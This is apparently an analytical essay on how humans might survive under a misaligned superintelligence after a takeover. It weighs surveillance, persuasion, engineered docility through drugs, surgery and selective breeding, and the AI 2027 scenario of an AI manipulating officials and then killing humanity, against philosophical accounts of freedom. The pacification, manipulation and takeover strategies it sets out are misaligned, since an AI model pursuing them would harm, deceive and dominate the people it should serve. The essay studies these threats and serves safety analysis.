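Some of the information the AI needs may not exist yet. A man with no dangerous plans today might form one next year after losing his daughter or meeting an old colleague on a train. Even a perfect scan of his brain today would not show whom he will meet. Predicting what he will do in the next hour is much easier, so an AI that can respond within minutes does not need to predict as far ahead as one that has to send a machine from another planet.

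Plotters who know that buying chips attracts attention can also adapt, by taking parts from old toys or working out their methods on paper before using a computer. Harmless people may do the same things. A mathematician working on efficient algorithms might be trying to improve weather forecasts or to find a shortcut to a rival superintelligence, and her notes could look the same either way. She might not yet know how she would use the result.

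Even if the AI's predictions were excellent, it would have trouble confirming that they were. To be 95 per cent confident that its monitors miss no more than one plotter in a hundred, it would need about 300 independent tests without a miss. For a limit of one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 tests. With only 800 dangerous people in the world, it would have to stage most of those 300,000, perhaps by tempting people with fake opportunities. Somebody who fell for a staged temptation might be easier to catch than a plotter who had spent years avoiding attention.

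Restraining people makes it even harder for the AI to learn from its mistakes. If it confines a woman because it expects her to build a rival AI in ten years, it never finds out whether she would have. It might confine thousands of harmless people this way and take the absence of rivals as proof that its predictions were right. To test those predictions, it would have to leave some suspects free under close watch, but an AI that considered a missed threat a billion times worse than a wrongful restraint would rarely take that risk.

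### How people behave when they know someone is watching

Surveillance can change people's behaviour even if nobody intervenes. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed how extensively the agency monitored the internet. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tested whether the news made people avoid Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects, which were legal to read.

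Jonathon Penney chose 48 articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, that matched terrorism-related keywords the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, more than 81 million in all. He also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Their stated reluctance was mild, averaging 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant very likely.

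Average monthly views fell by 19 per cent, from about 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards (Penney gives 19.5 per cent). To separate a sudden change from a gradual one, he fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, a method called an interrupted time series. This showed an immediate drop of over 30 per cent. But heavy traffic to the article on Hamas during fighting in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014 had distorted the trends, and without that article the drop was just under 25 per cent. Views had been rising by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and then fell by about 26,000 a month.

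Some of the drop was unrelated to terrorism, since views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15 per cent in the same month. That leaves about 10 percentage points that surveillance could explain. Penney compares this with Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's finding that Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by 5 per cent after the disclosures.

He also looked at articles that should not have worried readers. Views of articles on infrastructure fell by only about 2 per cent. Views of articles on domestic security agencies fell by about 19 per cent in one version of the analysis and 7 per cent in another. Neither drop is statistically significant, but a drop as large as 19 per cent may still be real, so this comparison supports his case only weakly.

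Penney repeated his analysis as an expert witness when the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA. The US Department of Justice paid the statistician Alan Salzberg to review it. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, found that monthly views of 35 of the 48 articles had peaked before May 2013, and only two articles peaked that month. He objected that Penney's method assumes a single break in June 2013 and so attributes earlier changes to the disclosures. He also thought that adding up views of such different articles was misleading, because a few popular ones, such as those on Pakistan and Iran, dominate the total. Views between 2015 and 2018 showed no long-term decline from pre-disclosure levels.

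The peaks are weaker evidence than they seem, because one news story can give an article its busiest month without changing the general level of interest. The assumed break is a bigger problem, because part of the June 2013 drop may be seasonal. Salzberg's graphs also show a dip in the summer of 2012.

Penney replied in *Second Penney Declaration* (2019) that most studies of this kind use aggregate data, and that Salzberg had hidden the trends by plotting all 48 articles on a scale that ran to 600,000 views, which made most of the lines too flat to read. Salzberg repeated his criticisms two weeks later in *Second Salzberg Declaration* (2019). The lawsuit ended in February 2023, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it (ACLU, *Wikimedia v. NSA*). Penney's data make a modest short-term effect plausible, but the evidence for a lasting one is weak.

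The NSA was already monitoring the internet before June 2013, so any chilling effect came from people learning about it. A superintelligence could therefore choose whether to cause this effect. If it announced that it was watching, fewer people might read about forbidden subjects out of curiosity, and its monitors would raise fewer false alarms. But determined plotters would probably be the least deterred and the most careful to hide. If it watched in secret, people would speak more freely and be easier to predict, though each intervention might make them suspect they were being watched.

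## Engineered predictability: changing people so that they stay harmless

The AI could alter people so that fewer become dangerous, rather than rely on surveillance to catch those who do. Even a small change in the average person could have a large effect. Suppose readiness to attack the AI varies among people as height does, with most near the average and very few at the extremes, and that only the 800 people most ready to attack, out of eight billion, would ever try to build a rival superintelligence. The table shows how many such people would remain if the AI changed the whole population slightly. It uses standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. For men's height, one standard deviation is about 7 centimetres.

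| Change in the population | Dangerous people among eight billion |
|---|---|
| None | 800 |
| The average falls by half a standard deviation | About 48 |
| The average falls by one standard deviation | About 2 |
| The average stays the same, but the spread narrows by a tenth | About 30 |
| The average falls by half a standard deviation, but the spread widens by a tenth | About 880 |

Making everyone slightly more docile would remove most of the danger people pose to the AI, and so would making them more alike. But a drug that calmed the average person could still leave the AI with more enemies than before if its effects varied enough from person to person. The AI therefore has reason to make people predictable as well as docile.

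These figures depend on the bell curve holding at the extremes, which would be hard to check, and on plotters having an unusual temperament. But even a calm, friendly engineer might conclude that humans should control their own future again.

### Rewards and surroundings

An AI could leave people's minds alone and change their incentives. In the town, it might give the best houses to families with no record of forbidden projects, and offer a gifted engineer an excellent workshop for building church organs. Plotters would have a lot to lose and would struggle to find helpers. The AI could reverse these incentives by changing the rules, though habits formed under the old rules might last for years.

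Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* predicts something similar without a takeover. Growing no-fly, no-ride and no-bank lists would narrow the lives of felons, dissidents and their families, while compliant people travel in robotaxis and private aircraft. The essay argues that an advanced AI would be more likely to domesticate people than to exterminate them, because it would need them to pay its server bills and keep squirrels from eating through its cables. An AI with robots to do its repairs would no longer have this reason to spare people, but it could still use the lists.

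Rewards work least well on the people who most threaten the AI. Bostrom worried about attackers whom no punishment would deter, and someone willing to die for human freedom is unlikely to give up that freedom for a reward such as a workshop.

### Persuasion

Persuasion changes what people believe or want. If residents came to think that a rival superintelligence would make their lives worse, fewer would try to build one and more would report those who did.

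Current AI systems are very persuasive. The preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. The gap narrowed slightly after the debaters practised against the same AI. It closed only when the researchers made the AI write at human speed, in messages of about 55 words instead of 294. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised nearly 15 pence more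 per person than professional fundraisers did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were hardly more likely to think a persuader had lied when more of its claims were false. Tailoring messages to each person may add less. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting findings. One study found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects.

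Most of the change in opinion did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up.

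The experiments are also weak evidence about deeper commitments, since people may hold their views on a policy much less firmly than their wish to be free. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. This matters a great deal for contained survival, because an AI that ran the town could talk to every resident every day. If the effect of a lifetime of conversations faded as quickly as the effect of one, the AI could undo it by ending them.

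### Entertainment and predictable users

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that making people more predictable already helps social media software get clicks. The software selects posts that users are likely to click on, which is easier when their tastes are predictable. It can therefore get more clicks by changing what users like, as well as by learning it. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this way, so the software could push users towards extremes even though nobody designed it to.

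In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, tested the mechanism on simulated users. Systems trained to maximise long-term engagement learned to shift the users' preferences. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers chose how the simulated preferences would respond.

Experiments on real feeds have had mixed results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. They spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a seven-week experiment on X in 2023.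 Switching people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed made some of their political opinions more conservative, but the opposite switch had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following these activists after it was turned off.

The X experiment suggests that a feed's effects can outlast it. But neither experiment measured whether users became easier to predict, so Russell's central claim remains largely untested on real people.

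A user who opens every call to revolt is highly predictable but might well revolt, so predictable clicks would not make people harmless either. An AI that wanted to stay safe would do better to offer games and stories so absorbing that people had little time or attention left to conspire. If it later took the entertainment away, people would get their time back, but those who had spent their youth on it might never have learned engineering.

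### Dependence on advice, and the ending of *AI 2027*

People who let an AI make their decisions may lose the ability to make them alone. A resident who asks the AI about everything from marriage to plumbing also reveals her plans, and the AI can steer her by leaving things out of its answers. If the advice stopped, she would have to relearn how to manage without it. If it stopped after a few generations had relied on it, there might be nobody left who could teach people how to do that.

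The main published scenario in which an AI pacifies a population, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), combines dependence with luxury and entertainment. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it their best guess about the future but only one of many possibilities, and they wrote two endings. In the "race" ending, the fictional company OpenBrain keeps using a misaligned AI, Agent-4, despite warnings from its safety team. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests.

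By December 2027, senior American officials are talking to Agent-5 for hours every day. Losing it would feel to them like working without a laptop and being abandoned by their best friend. In 2028 the public gets access too, and Agent-5 helps governments manage job losses so well that workers are happy to be replaced. In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace their AIs with a shared one, Consensus-1, which inherits the misaligned goals of both. By the end of that year most people either pretend to do their old jobs or live on a luxurious basic income, and most of those who are still scared or unhappy choose "hyper-entertainment" over protest.

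In early 2030 Consensus-1's factories spread into areas where people live. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that people are too much of an obstacle, kills most of them with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or possible revival. By 2035 there are bioengineered human-like creatures, which the scenario describes as "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit in office-like rooms all day, reading about what the AI is doing and approving of everything, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

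*AI 2027* expresses doubt that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into anything it wanted, so in its scenario Agent-5 relies mostly on ordinary lobbying and office politics, which it does extremely well.

The population in the scenario becomes docile, but Consensus-1 still kills people because they are in the way of its factories, and their docility gives it no reason to build elsewhere. People live in luxury only while the AI is still gathering power. Once it has complete control, it kills everyone. The scenario therefore never reaches contained survival, and the creatures, however predictable, do not count as survivors.

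### Drugs and brain surgery

A plot that takes years requires lasting anger or hope and much concentration. An AI could weaken any of these by putting a drug in the water supply, and the effect would wear off if the AI stopped adding it. Residents who suspected this might collect rainwater, so the AI would have to check that everyone was still taking the drug.

Surgery or an implant could make the change last, as the operation on Sledge does in Williamson's story. An AI could switch off an implant but could not easily replace tissue it had cut away.

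The wish to build a rival probably doesn't have its own place in the brain. It may draw on curiosity, memory, love for one's children and a dislike of taking orders, all of which people also use for other things. A superintelligence might find a way to remove only the wish, but nobody knows whether the brain allows this. A crude operation would make people less dangerous by making them less capable in general.

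### Breeding, and the Siberian foxes

An AI could also let only the most docile people have children. An experiment on foxes shows how quickly selective breeding can change an animal's temperament.

The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk in 1959 (Dugatkin 2018, *The silver fox domestication experiment*). He wanted to know whether selecting for tameness alone would also produce other traits common in domestic animals, such as floppy ears and curly tails. He started with 30 male and 100 female foxes from fur farms. Researchers tested how the foxes reacted to people, for example by putting a hand into the cage, and bred from roughly the tamest tenth of each generation. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* gives the shares selected for breeding as about 5 per cent of males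 and 20 per cent of females.

Within six generations, some foxes licked the experimenters' hands, wagged their tails when people approached and whined when people left. By the fifteenth generation, the foxes' stress hormone levels were about half those of wild foxes. Friendly foxes were a small minority at first, but Dugatkin reports that they are now the vast majority.

Dugatkin writes that the experiment started from effectively wild foxes. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, dispute this. They trace the foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred them in captivity since the 1880s. In 1928 a promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to start the Russian industry. The Canadian foxes were already unusually friendly, and Belyaev chose exceptionally calm animals from their descendants. All 24 experimental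 foxes in one genetic study had Canadian ancestry through their mothers.

This history makes the speed of the change less surprising. Belyaev could increase the frequency of gene variants that the foxes already carried, without waiting for new ones to arise. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* also concludes that the rapid response in the first ten generations strongly suggests that selection acted on existing variation. When Belyaev tried the same thing with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and he gave up.

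The remaining dispute is mostly about the ears and tails. Lord and colleagues argue that several of these traits were present on the Canadian farms before anyone in Russia selected for tameness. *Defining the domestication syndrome*, a reply, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but says that a small core of shared traits is real. Lord and colleagues do not deny that the selected foxes inherit differences in social behaviour, the result that matters for engineered predictability.

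A standard formula in genetics gives a rough idea of how fast breeding could change people. The average of the next generation moves by

R = h²S,

where S is how far the chosen parents are above the old average, and h² is the heritability, the part of that difference which they pass on. Suppose the heritability of docility is one-third, an invented figure. If only the most docile tenth of people have children, S is about 1.75 standard deviations, so the average rises by about 0.58 in each generation. Two generations, or about fifty years, would move it by more than one standard deviation. In the opening table, a shift of one standard deviation leaves only about two dangerous people in eight billion.

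But to keep the population from shrinking, each couple would need about twenty children, or the AI would need artificial wombs. A milder rule might stop only the least docile tenth from having children. Average docility would then rise by about 0.065 standard deviations per generation, so a shift of one standard deviation would take nearly 400 years.

The foxes are an imperfect guide to how people would change. A person who hated the AI could pretend to be docile in order to be allowed children, whereas a fox cannot know that licking a hand will earn it offspring. Tameness also did not make the foxes stupid. Dugatkin reports that the tame foxes follow a human gaze as well as dogs do, and that wild foxes do not. Gentle people might likewise still be able to build a rival AI.

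Breeding for tameness may also leave old motives in place. According to *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 scientific opinion, domestication usually changes how easily something triggers a behaviour without removing the urge behind it. When researchers bred junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, to be less afraid of people, the birds became calmer and less exploratory but still wanted to perch and bathe in dust. People bred for docility might still want to govern themselves, and might act on that desire if provoked severely enough.

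An AI could reverse the breeding over several generations if the old gene variants survived or the AI had stored them. Editing genes directly might make or reverse the change in a single generation, but the AI would have to know which genes to edit. The residents could not recover the lost traits within their own lifetimes, and might not know they had lost anything.

### When alteration amounts to death

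In notes published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI turns them into someone extremely different without their informed consent. He also counts them as dead if, without that consent, it changes them in a way they would consider about as bad as death, or worse.

A mild sedative would usually not count as death, because somebody who is a little slower to anger still loves the same people and wants most of the same things. But the definition depends partly on what each person thinks of the change, so being drugged for life would count as death for someone who sincerely considered it as bad as dying.

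If the AI removed people's interest in science, a baker who never thinks about science might not notice, but a physicist who has spent forty years on one problem might lose her work, most of her friendships and her sense of purpose. By Greenblatt's definition, the operation could count as killing the physicist but not the baker, and the AI would have more reason to perform it on the physicist.

Rewriting someone's personality is the clearest case. If the AI turns a suspicious, stubborn man into a trusting one who is eager to please, with new friends and ambitions, he counts as dead under the definition, even if he remembers his childhood and says he has never been happier. His later approval does not matter, because the AI produced it.

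An AI could avoid such an obvious break by making a hundred small changes over thirty years. No single change would create an extremely different person, but together they might. The definition can cover this case if the comparison is with the person as they were before the first change. That comparison would still be difficult, because people change a good deal in thirty years even without intervention.

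Informed consent would also be hard to establish. An AI could persuade residents to ask for the operation and would control most of what they knew about it. Participants in the persuasion experiments could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false. If residents could do no better, their signatures would be weak evidence that they understood what they had agreed to.

Breeding falls outside the definition because it changes no existing person. A child bred to be docile has no earlier self to lose. Greenblatt counts an outcome as human extinction if every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover. That is about twelve generations, more than Belyaev needed to transform his foxes. An AI could therefore breed a population that would never resist it, and the outcome would count as survival as long as the population was still human.

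### Altering what the AI meant to keep

An AI that keeps people because it values them as they are has a reason not to alter them, just as someone who loves wolves would not protect them by breeding them into lapdogs. An AI that respects other beings' boundaries has an even stronger reason, since altering a mind violates those boundaries more than confinement does.

The earlier model of the fond AI can be used to estimate how much this objection would restrain it. The AI values human survival at 2 billionths of everything it cares about. Guarding people uses up 0.1 billionths, and the remaining risk that they ruin it counts for another 0.1 billionths multiplied by its caution, λ. Altering people to make them completely harmless would remove both losses but destroy part of what the AI values in them. When λ is 1, the AI would gain 0.2 billionths, so alteration is worthwhile only if it destroys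 less than 10 per cent of that value. When λ is 10, the gain is 1.1 billionths and the limit rises to 55 per cent.

Altering people could save them from a very cautious AI. In the original model, when λ is 100, the fond AI kills everyone because guarding them seems too risky. If it could make them completely harmless, it would keep them, even if it no longer valued anything about them, because killing them carries a small risk of ruin. But people altered that thoroughly might already count as dead by Greenblatt's definition.

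An AI could also limit the damage by altering only suspects. If its monitors flagged the 800 dangerous people and, mistakenly, 8,000 harmless ones, it could operate on those 8,800 and leave nearly eight billion people unchanged. It would then lose very little of what it valued, though the operations on the harmless people might be irreversible.

The objection does not apply to an AI that wants only the appearance of humanity. If it keeps people to impress outside observers, it can alter them freely as long as the observers cannot tell. If it wants praise, it can create people who do nothing but praise it. A reader of Greenblatt's notes on the Redwood Research page expects an AI with a distorted concern for humans to almost always simulate "low fidelity humans" who praise its work all day. But an AI with such a motive would not need the people who were alive at the takeover. In *AI 2027*,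 for example, the creatures that approve of what the AI does appear only after everyone else is dead.

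## What agency each arrangement would leave

How much freedom people would keep under a misaligned superintelligence depends partly on what freedom is. A woman who may do anything except build a rival superintelligence has nearly as many options as she had before the takeover, but she has them only because the AI allows it.

Three forms of contained survival would leave people different kinds of agency. In a self-governing reserve, people live inside a border without advanced computers but otherwise run their own affairs. In an open world with an AI veto, people travel freely and own whatever they like, while the AI watches them and blocks only what could endanger it. In a contented altered population, the AI has used drugs, surgery or breeding so that almost nobody wants what it forbids, and it hardly needs a border or veto.

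Agency can mean having many options, being free of anyone's power to interfere, making choices that are one's own, or belonging to a people that decides its own future. An arrangement can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

### The range of options

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure of how much influence an agent has over what happens to it. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as status does for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and they wanted one quantity that covered all these cases. They took it from the theory of communication, where the capacity of a telephone line is the most information it can carry from speaker to listener. Klyubin and colleagues treat the world as such a line, with a person's actions at one end and what the person later perceives at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of this line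 in bits:

E = max I(A; S),

where A is the action, S is what the person perceives afterwards, and I(A; S) is the information that S carries about A. The maximum covers all possible ways of choosing the action.

When each action has only one possible result, the formula reduces to E = log₂ n, where n is the number of results the person can tell apart. Suppose a woman in the open world could do eight things on a free afternoon, each with a different result. Her empowerment is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions can pick out one result in eight. One of her options is to wire together chips for a rival AI. If the superintelligence changes her mind on the way to the workshop and she goes swimming instead, which was already one of her options, seven results remain. Her empowerment is then log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, a loss of only 6 per cent.

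If a drone takes her chips away in front of her, her empowerment is still 3 bits, because she can distinguish that result from the other seven.

The logarithm also makes large losses look small. If the swimming veto applies on ten such afternoons, her empowerment falls from 30 bits to about 28, but the number of ways the ten afternoons could go falls by nearly three-quarters, from about 1.07 billion to about 282 million. The same happens in the reserve. Suppose, with invented figures, that a young person could lead a million distinguishable lives in the open world but only a thousand in the reserve. The reserve rules out 99.9% of those possible lives, but empowerment falls only by half, from about 20 bits to about 10.

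Changing what people want would not lower their empowerment, which measures what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does it (*Empowerment – an Introduction*, 2013). A man who has lost all interest in computing still counts as able to wire up the chips. His empowerment would fall only if the AI had also taken away a skill or a sense he would need to do so.

Klyubin and colleagues count a result toward a person's empowerment only if that person perceives it. In their example, a neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the effect, it adds nothing to your empowerment. People running as software inside a convincing copy of the Earth would therefore have as much empowerment as people on the real one.

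More basically, the formula leaves out what people want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has one of four possible goals and three moves to reach it. One robot blocks all four goals but lets the person play with a board of seven switches. At each move the person can flip one switch or none, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 courses of events, or 9 bits. Another robot freezes the board and lets the person reach any one of the four goals at any of the three moves, or none of them, which allows only 13 courses of events, or about 3.7 bits. An AI that maximised human empowerment would choose the switchboard. A reserve full of games and hobbies could likewise score well while blocking everything its residents cared about.

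Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure by Heitzig and Potham that starts from goals. For each goal g that a person might have, let c_g be the chance that they would reach it if they tried. The person's power is

log₂ (c₁^ζ + c₂^ζ + … + c_N^ζ),

where N is the number of goals. The exponent ζ (zeta), at least 1 here, sets how strongly the measure favours a few reliable goals over many uncertain ones. With the switchboard, every c_g is zero and the person has no power at all. With the helpful robot, every c_g is 1 and the person's power is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

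A veto barely changes even this measure. If people could be sure of reaching any of a hundred goals and the AI blocks one, their power falls from 6.64 bits to 6.63. The formula gives every goal the same weight, no matter who holds it. That seems right for a baker who has never thought about computers, but it understates the loss to an engineer whose only ambition is the blocked goal of freeing humanity.

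People who can achieve their goals also reveal them to an observer. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this for mutually exclusive goals that the observer initially considers equally likely. In their example with two goals, a person reaches whichever they pursue nine times in ten, and an observer gains 0.9 of a possible 1 bit about which goal it was. An AI that left people capable would learn a great deal from their successes, so its ability to predict them would not show that they lacked agency. Nor would it show that they had any, because if somebody swapped the controls so that pursuing either goal led to the other result, the observer would still gain 0.9 bits even though the person would never succeed.

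### Living at the AI's discretion

An AI that blocked only one option in a million would still have complete power over the people it spared. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that such power makes people unfree even if nobody uses it. His *Domination and Subordination* (2026) traces the idea to ancient Rome, where the slave was the model of an unfree person, however much latitude the master allowed. A free person could make a standard range of choices as they wished, under the protection of the law and regardless of what others wanted.

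*Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this idea to AI, quotes Pettit's three-part definition from 1996. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in some of the other's choices, can do so whenever it likes, and will not suffer for it. A superintelligence that has won a takeover meets all three conditions. In the open world it forbids only work on a rival, but nobody could stop it from forbidding marriage tomorrow. The reserve's town council governs only as long as the AI lets it. In the altered population, the AI has already used its power on people's minds.

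Many people would reply that unused power harms nobody. If the AI never forbids marriage, people can still marry. *Digital Domination* names Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer among the philosophers who prefer a theory of freedom based on interference. Such a theory can still count a dangerous master as a threat to freedom, because the chance that he will interfere makes people's future options less secure. But the loss of freedom is only as large as that chance. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the AI will ever extend its ban, then on this view people in the open world are almost entirely free.

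Pettit's answer depends on why interference is unlikely. A slave might escape the whip because the master is kind, because the slave flatters a cruel master, or because the slave never does anything the master dislikes. If a low chance of interference were enough for freedom, slaves could free themselves by flattering their masters better. Pettit thinks this is absurd, because free people are protected by something other than a master's goodwill. Residents who praised the AI in their kitchens, knowing it was listening, might be safer than their neighbours but would be no freer.

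Pettit's 2026 paper responds to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who challenged this use of freedom in 2023. Kolodny thinks such power is wrong because it makes one person inferior to another in a social hierarchy, and that a hierarchy is less objectionable if people can leave it. The disagreement matters more when the master is a machine, because Pettit's objection applies whenever people are subject to somebody's will, while it is less clear that an AI which takes no part in human society can be anybody's social superior.

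Pettit's remedy for domination is "antipower", or power in return over whoever governs you. Citizens get some of it from courts and elections. But people who could hold a superintelligence to account could probably also endanger it, which contained survival rules out. The AI might promise to keep its ban narrow, much as Thompson imagines a ruler binding itself to fixed taxes, but it could break the promise at will. It could end the domination without human help only by rebuilding itself so that it could no longer widen the ban. People would then live under something like a fixed law, though one they had no part in making.

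Non-domination is therefore a poor guide to which arrangement people should prefer. Pettit allows for degrees of domination, but in all three arrangements the AI could interfere with any choice anyone makes. A benevolent caretaker with the same powers would also dominate people.

### Frankfurt's controller

Someone who lives at another's discretion may still make her own choices. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, attacked the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. He began with a man called Jones, who decides for his own reasons to do something. Somebody then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones would have given in, but he acts only on his earlier decision. Frankfurt thinks Jones is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him.

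A critic could reply that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty. Frankfurt therefore constructed a case in which Jones has no such option. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before he makes one of the two choices. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will change his decision with a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but Frankfurt thinks it would be unreasonable to excuse him, because everything happened just as it would have without Black.

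A superintelligence with a veto is in the position of Black in Harry Frankfurt's thought experiment, who intervenes only if a person is about to choose something he doesn't want. If a woman bakes bread all her life because she loves it, the choice is her own, even if the AI would have stopped her from taking up computer science.

*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common objection to Frankfurt, known as the "flicker of freedom" reply. Black can act only if he sees some early sign that Jones is about to choose differently, so Jones must have at least the small alternative of giving that sign. Giving a sign seems too little to make anybody responsible for anything, but under containment it matters a great deal how far people can get before the AI intervenes. If it waits until a plotter is about to switch on the rival, people can still wish for independence, argue about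 it and make plans. If it intervenes at the first sign of the wish, they can do no more than give that sign.

Responsibility for an act depends on how the act came about, whereas control depends on what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) accepts that Frankfurt's cases separate the two, but denies that they show responsibility is compatible with determinism. Frankfurt writes of Jones, the agent in his example, "What action he performs is not up to him."

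Over a lifetime, the lack of control matters more. Suppose a woman makes a thousand important decisions, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance that the AI would reverse it. For any single decision, the AI will almost certainly stay idle and the choice will be entirely hers. But the chance that it steps in at least once is about 63 per cent, and the decision it reverses might have changed the rest of her life. Even if it never steps in, her life could only have gone in directions the AI allowed, so she can take credit for each thing she did but was not in charge of where her life went.

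### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, imagined a controller like Black for all of humanity. Their God Machine is a computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only when someone is about to commit a gravely immoral act such as murder, torture or rape, and makes that person decide against it or forget the idea. It leaves petty theft and tax evasion alone because Savulescu and Persson regard interference as bad in itself and justified only when it prevents a greater evil.

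Persson and Savulescu point out that the law already forbids serious crimes. In a passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, they write that the machine only makes impossible what people were not free to do anyway. They say the absence of victims outweighs any loss. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they concede that the machine goes further than the law, because people can break a law and take the punishment, while the machine removes the ability to commit the crime as well as the freedom.

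The philosopher John Harris, a persistent critic of Persson and Savulescu, argued in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) that the reliable ways to make people more moral are upbringing, education and better thinking in general. He later compared living with such a controller to being in a room that you don't know is locked and so are not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu reply that a man who could check the door, but doesn't because he wants to stay, stays freely. They think it would be odd if his freedom depended on a lock he chose not to test.

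In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris answers that people can lose freedom without noticing. If officials secretly cancel your passport and you never try to travel, the freedom you were proud of it giving you is an illusion. Or suppose a seriously ill man keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case he needs it, and the machine replaces them with sugar pills. He may die naturally without ever opening the bottle, but Harris thinks the machine has still taken something from him.

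Harris also cites John Locke, who three centuries earlier described a man in a locked room and concluded that he stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave. Both sides seem partly right, since the man is responsible for staying and has also lost the power to go.

*Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* identifies two reasons Harris gives for valuing the freedom to do wrong, which seem compatible: autonomy requires this freedom, and virtue would be impossible without it. Frankfurt's case weakens the argument about virtue, because a person who never wanted to murder anyone deserves as much credit with the machine in place as without it. It weakens the argument about autonomy much less.

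In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow applies Pettit's argument to the machine. The techniques it uses on would-be murderers could control anyone's motives, so it dominates everyone even when it isn't intervening. Sparrow thinks this removes people's freedom altogether, not just their freedom to do evil. He also expects authoritarian governments would find it much easier to make people docile than to make them good.

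The main defence of the God Machine is that its veto protects human victims. This defence does not apply to a misaligned superintelligence, whose veto would protect the AI itself. Its ban on building a second superintelligence might also protect people if the rival would kill everyone, but the AI would enforce the ban even if the rival were friendly to humans.

How much agency people keep also depends on how the AI enforces its ban. If it seizes an engineer's chips, she has still decided to build a rival, and the AI has only stopped her from doing it. If it alters her mind so that she decides to go swimming, Frankfurt's defence no longer applies, because the controller has acted and the new decision is not her own. Seizing the chips looks more violent, but it leaves her more the author of her decisions.

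### Contentment

In the altered population, the AI has acted on everyone. A man who doesn't want to leave the town may feel no pressure, but he feels that way because the AI operated on him. Frankfurt's example can't be used to show that the wish is his own, because the controller in that example never intervenes.

Savulescu and Persson offer an argument that the altered man may still be partly free. We usually think people who are kind by nature act freely, and if they do, it is hard to see why someone who got the same temperament from a drug could not. Sparrow replies that freedom also depends on how people treat each other. A teacher who tries to change a pupil has to be ready to give reasons, and the pupil may answer back and change the teacher's mind. Someone who uses a drug to change the pupil treats the pupil as an object. On this view, two people with identical brains could differ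 in how free they are because of how they came to be that way.

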